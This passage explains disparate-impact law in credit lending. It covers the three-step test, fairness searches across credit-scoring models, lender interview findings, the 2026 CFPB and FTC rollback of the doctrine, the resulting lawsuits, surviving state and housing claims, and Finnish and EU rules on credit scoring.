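The doctrine comes from employment law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against an employer that required a high-school diploma and test scores for jobs that didn't need them, which shut out more Black than white workers. Until July 2026, the CFPB's Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, applied the same idea to credit. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an article from the National Consumer Law Center, reproduces the old wording. A claim has three steps:

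1. The plaintiff shows that a particular practice burdens a protected group disproportionately.
2. The lender shows that the practice meets a legitimate business need.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that another practice would meet the need as well with a smaller disparity.

In an invented example using the college variable, a lender approves anyone who scores at least 600 points and deducts 20 points if the applicant's college has a high default rate. An applicant who would otherwise score 610 gets 590, and the lender refuses the loan. For the first step, the plaintiff's expert recalculates every score without the deduction. If the deduction alone caused the lender to refuse 12 in every 100 Black applicants and 5 in every 100 white applicants, it added 7 percentage points to the denial gap.

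The plaintiffs suing Wells Fargo failed to win class certification because they couldn't show which part of a system with 14,000 rules caused the disparity. Earnest's scorecard would have been much easier to examine, since the college variable had its own subscore. A modern model with hundreds of interacting features is closer to the Wells Fargo system in how hard it is to examine.

At the second step, the lender would argue that borrowers from colleges with high default rates are riskier. This may be true on average, but the lender would need evidence that those rates predicted default among its own applicants. Massachusetts alleged that Earnest lacked a proper procedure for checking this. People who refinance student loans may also differ from a college's other former students, so a nationwide average could mislead even if it is accurate.

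For the third step, the plaintiff might propose replacing the college's average with more information about the applicant's own income and repayment record. Earnest kept refinancing loans after it dropped the variable, which suggests that it could lend without using the average. A court would still want to know whether the model predicted default as well after the change, and the settlement doesn't include that comparison.

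### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Lenders can take the third step before anyone sues, by training alternative models and comparing them. Lawyers use the term "less discriminatory algorithm" for an alternative with similar performance and a smaller disparity. In this invented example, a lender tests three alternatives to its current model.

| Model | AUC | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Adverse impact ratio |
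|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 0.750 | 80% | 60% | 0.75 |
| Without college default rate | 0.749 | 80% | 62% | 0.78 |
| Without college default rate or school rank | 0.745 | 79% | 67% | 0.85 |
| Credit history only | 0.720 | 76% | 71% | 0.93 |

The choice depends on how much accuracy the lender will give up. If it accepts no loss, it keeps the current model. If it allows the AUC to fall by 1%, to 0.7425, it can choose the third model, which passes the four-fifths test. The last model has the smallest disparity, but its AUC is 4% lower, so the lender could reasonably argue that it doesn't perform as well.

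Most of the practitioners who described their methods to Black and colleagues relied on "drop-one" analysis, in which the lender retrains the model without each feature in turn and checks the disparity. In the example, removing only the college default rate hardly helps because the model gives more weight to school rank. A lender using drop-one analysis would never test removing both. Several interviewees said that the method no longer works for complex models.

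A few lenders search more thoroughly. They train many models, sometimes thousands, with different features and settings, then choose the fairest one whose performance is within 1–2% of the best. One engineer's firm set a budget for the search and treated the result as evidence that it couldn't have done better, an approach similar to the stopping rule that Hays and colleagues proposed. The firm's lawyers accepted the search because it used demographic data only to compare finished models and didn't give the data to the models.

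Other lenders accept no loss of performance. One outside adviser described a model with a KS of 0.5 whose builders rejected alternatives at 0.48 and 0.49. The KS, or Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, is the largest gap between the share of defaulters and the share of other borrowers who score below the same point:

$$KS = \max_s \left|F_{\text{default}}(s) - F_{\text{repaid}}(s)\right|$$

If 70% of defaulters and 20% of other borrowers score below 600, and no other cutoff separates the two groups better, the KS statistic is 0.5. Another adviser complained that modelers treated a change of 0.000001 in the AUC as meaningful.

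That degree of precision is hard to defend. In a test on 10,000 loans with 1,000 defaults, an AUC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.009. Comparing two models on the same loans is more precise, but a difference of a millionth would still be meaningless. The first adviser also pointed out that lenders let a model's performance slip by 2.5% or 5% over time before they retrain it. Retraining costs money, so the two cases aren't identical, but a lender that accepts such a loss to put off retraining can't easily call a smaller one unacceptable when accepting it would reduce a disparity.

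### Why lenders test their models

Every regulated lender represented in Black and colleagues' 35 interviews had a team responsible for fair lending, but these teams' influence varied widely. At some lenders, model builders could be told that a model had failed a test and needed changing, but they weren't allowed to see the results. Executives could also reject the team's advice and accept the legal risk. At one bank, the team often didn't run statistical tests on ordinary credit models, partly because it wasn't sure what it would change in response to the results.

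Lenders usually tested only for differences by race and sex, although the law protects other groups too. One engineer said firms had little interest in going further because regulators were satisfied.

The interviews suggest that lenders tested their models mainly because of supervision. Federal examiners inspect lenders regularly and can ask for a model's test results without waiting for a complaint, whereas the federal agency that handles employment discrimination acts almost entirely on complaints. One lawyer said that without the legal risk "we wouldn't even do this review", and worried more about an unpleasant examination than about lawsuits. Examiners also expected this lawyer's institution to document its searches for less discriminatory models. Lawsuits and settlements still had some effect, since fair-lending staff used other companies' settlements to argue for higher standards.

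Supervision is likely to work better than lawsuits because an examiner can ask for the model, the other applicants' scores and the alternatives the lender considered. A refused applicant can't see any of these, and the stated reason for refusal may be wrong.

But supervision can encourage paperwork instead of change. Some lenders wrote memos justifying a disparity, or ran a search mainly to have something to show the examiners. Black and colleagues didn't interview anyone from smaller lenders or state regulators, and some participants may have made their own programs sound better than they were. The interviews are better evidence of why lenders run tests than of how much the tests reduce discrimination. They also took place before the CFPB changed its rules.

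### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to stop enforcing disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The FDIC removed the doctrine from its examination manual that August and now looks only for disparate treatment, according to OBA's *Disparate impact deleted from FDIC exam manual* (2025). The law firm Hinshaw reports in *The CFPB’s Proposed Disparate Impact Amendments to Regulation B* that the CFPB closed the parts of its examinations and investigations that relied on disparate impact and ended existing orders based on it. The supervision that lenders described in the interviews had therefore weakened before the rules changed.

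The CFPB's new rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), was published on April 22, 2026 and took effect on July 21. Under the amended Regulation B, the effects test, or disparate impact test, no longer applies under the 1974 Act. A neutral factor can still count as discrimination if a lender designs or uses it as a proxy, intending to help or harm a protected group. Massachusetts did not allege that Earnest chose the college variable for that purpose. A lender that trains a group-blind model on biased records usually has no such intention either, so the CFPB's new reading would rarely cover inherited bias.

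The CFPB argues mainly from the wording of the Act, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics. According to the CFPB, laws that the Supreme Court has read to cover disparate impact contain language about effects, and this one doesn't. The employment provision in *Griggs*, for example, forbids practices that "adversely affect" workers because of their race. Regulators had instead relied on congressional reports from the 1970s. The CFPB also argued that the doctrine could push lenders to balance approvals by race, which might violate the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*.

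Opponents, including 21 state attorneys general, want to keep the old interpretation. NCLC argues that Congress modeled the Act on *Griggs*. A 1976 Senate report supports this, since it said courts could look at the effects of a lender's practices and named *Griggs* as a guide. NCLC also argues that regulators and courts applied the doctrine to credit for 50 years, while Congress amended the Act without removing it. Finally, it argues that the Act's wording is enough to support the doctrine, because the Supreme Court dealt with similar wording in *Griggs*.

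The CFPB has the better argument about the law's wording, but its opponents are stronger on what Congress intended in 1976. The Supreme Court has never decided the question for credit. Since its 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, so a court could reject the CFPB's new interpretation, just as it could have rejected the old one.

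The rule also limits special purpose credit programs, which let lenders offer credit to groups who would otherwise struggle to get it. For-profit lenders can no longer use race, color, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible. These programs had given them a legal way to consider those characteristics, which they can't do in ordinary pricing.

### The FTC's decision

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the 1974 Act against car dealers and other nonbank lenders, followed on August 7, 2026, according to Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement*. It voted 2–0 to stop bringing disparate-impact claims altogether, though it will still pursue disparate treatment. It also relaxed some obligations under earlier settlements with two car dealership groups and one individual.

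The *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* argues that disparate-impact doctrine gives enforcement agencies enormous discretion because almost every policy affects some groups more than others. It adds that a company can reliably avoid liability only by balancing its outcomes by race.

The interview evidence doesn't fit that last claim well. Black and colleagues found lenders that justified their disparities, rejected fairer models over tiny losses of accuracy or didn't test at all. The constitutional objection has some basis, because lenders do use race data when they search for less discriminatory models, but choosing between two finished models is very different from setting a quota.

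The commissioners also criticize BISG, which estimates race from surname and address, because an agency that uses it has to infer both the racial gap and the discrimination. The objection is fair, since Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez found that BISG could even reverse a gap between two groups. It applies less to home loans, because lenders normally record those applicants' race.

### Lawsuits over the federal and state rules

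The National Fair Housing Alliance sued the CFPB in Washington, D.C., in May 2026. It argues that the rule contradicts the 1974 Act and that the CFPB broke the rules for making regulations, for example by giving the public only 32 days to comment. The CFPB still received about 64,500 comments. The alliance also disputes the acting director's authority to issue the rule. It didn't ask for a temporary order blocking the rule, which took effect while the case continued.

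On October 29, the National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed a second lawsuit, this time in federal court in Massachusetts. Rouzer reports that they are challenging the removal of disparate impact, the limits on special purpose credit programs, and a weaker ban on discouraging applicants. The first case was still in progress then, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. The rule remains in force for now.

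In New Jersey, by contrast, mortgage lenders are trying to block a detailed disparate-impact rule that the state adopted in December 2025. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued the state on September 3, 2026, arguing that the rule violates equal protection and conflicts with federal law (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). No judge had ruled when Romero's article appeared the next day.

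According to the association, the New Jersey rule lets plaintiffs rely on national or census figures instead of data on a lender's own applicants. Such figures are poor evidence of how a lender treats its applicants, although applicant data leave out anyone the lender discouraged from applying.

The association also objects that the rule reverses the burden of proof at the third step in home lending, so the lender has to prove that no less discriminatory alternative exists. That is hard to prove because a lender can't train every possible model. But plaintiffs would also struggle to prove that an alternative exists, because they can't retrain the model without the lender's data. Requiring lenders to document a search with a reasonable stopping point would be fairer than putting the whole burden on either side.

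### Claims that borrowers can still bring

Borrowers can still bring disparate-impact claims over home loans under the Fair Housing Act of 1968. The Supreme Court confirmed this in 2015 in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project*. The Act covers loans to buy, improve or maintain a home, and other loans secured by the home. In January 2026, the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed repealing its disparate-impact regulation, but an agency can't overturn the Court's decision.

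The 1968 Act doesn't cover ordinary student loans, car loans or credit cards, so protection for those borrowers depends more on where they live. New York and Illinois are among the states whose credit laws allow disparate-impact claims. On the day the CFPB published its rule, New York's financial regulator reminded lenders that such claims were still possible there. Nationwide lenders therefore have a reason to keep testing their models, although state regulators would have to replace much of the federal supervision. People can also sue under the 1974 Act, but they would have to persuade a court to reject the CFPB's interpretation.

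Massachusetts could probably still bring a case like the one against Earnest. The state alleged that using the college variable violated the 1974 Act and was unfair under Massachusetts consumer protection law. The state-law claim doesn't depend on the CFPB's view of the federal Act.

### Credit scoring in Finland and the European Union

In a Finnish case, a lender scored people directly by protected characteristics. In 2015 a man applied to the finance company Svea Ekonomi for credit to buy building materials online. The company used statistics on groups of people instead of examining his income and finances. He lost points because he was a man and because his first language was Finnish, not Swedish. His age and address also counted. He would have qualified if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. In 2018 Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal ruled that this was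 discrimination, banned the practice and threatened the company with a €100,000 fine if it continued.

Like the cohort default rate, Svea Ekonomi's system scored an applicant by how other people had repaid. But it used sex and language directly, so in American terms this was closer to disparate treatment, and the tribunal did not need to look for a hidden proxy.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Developers will have to check their training data for bias, document how the system works and allow for human oversight. Lenders will have to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. Under strict conditions, developers may also use sensitive data such as ethnicity to find and correct bias, a practice many American lenders consider too risky. The Act sets no limit on the difference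 in approval rates between groups. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2, 2027.
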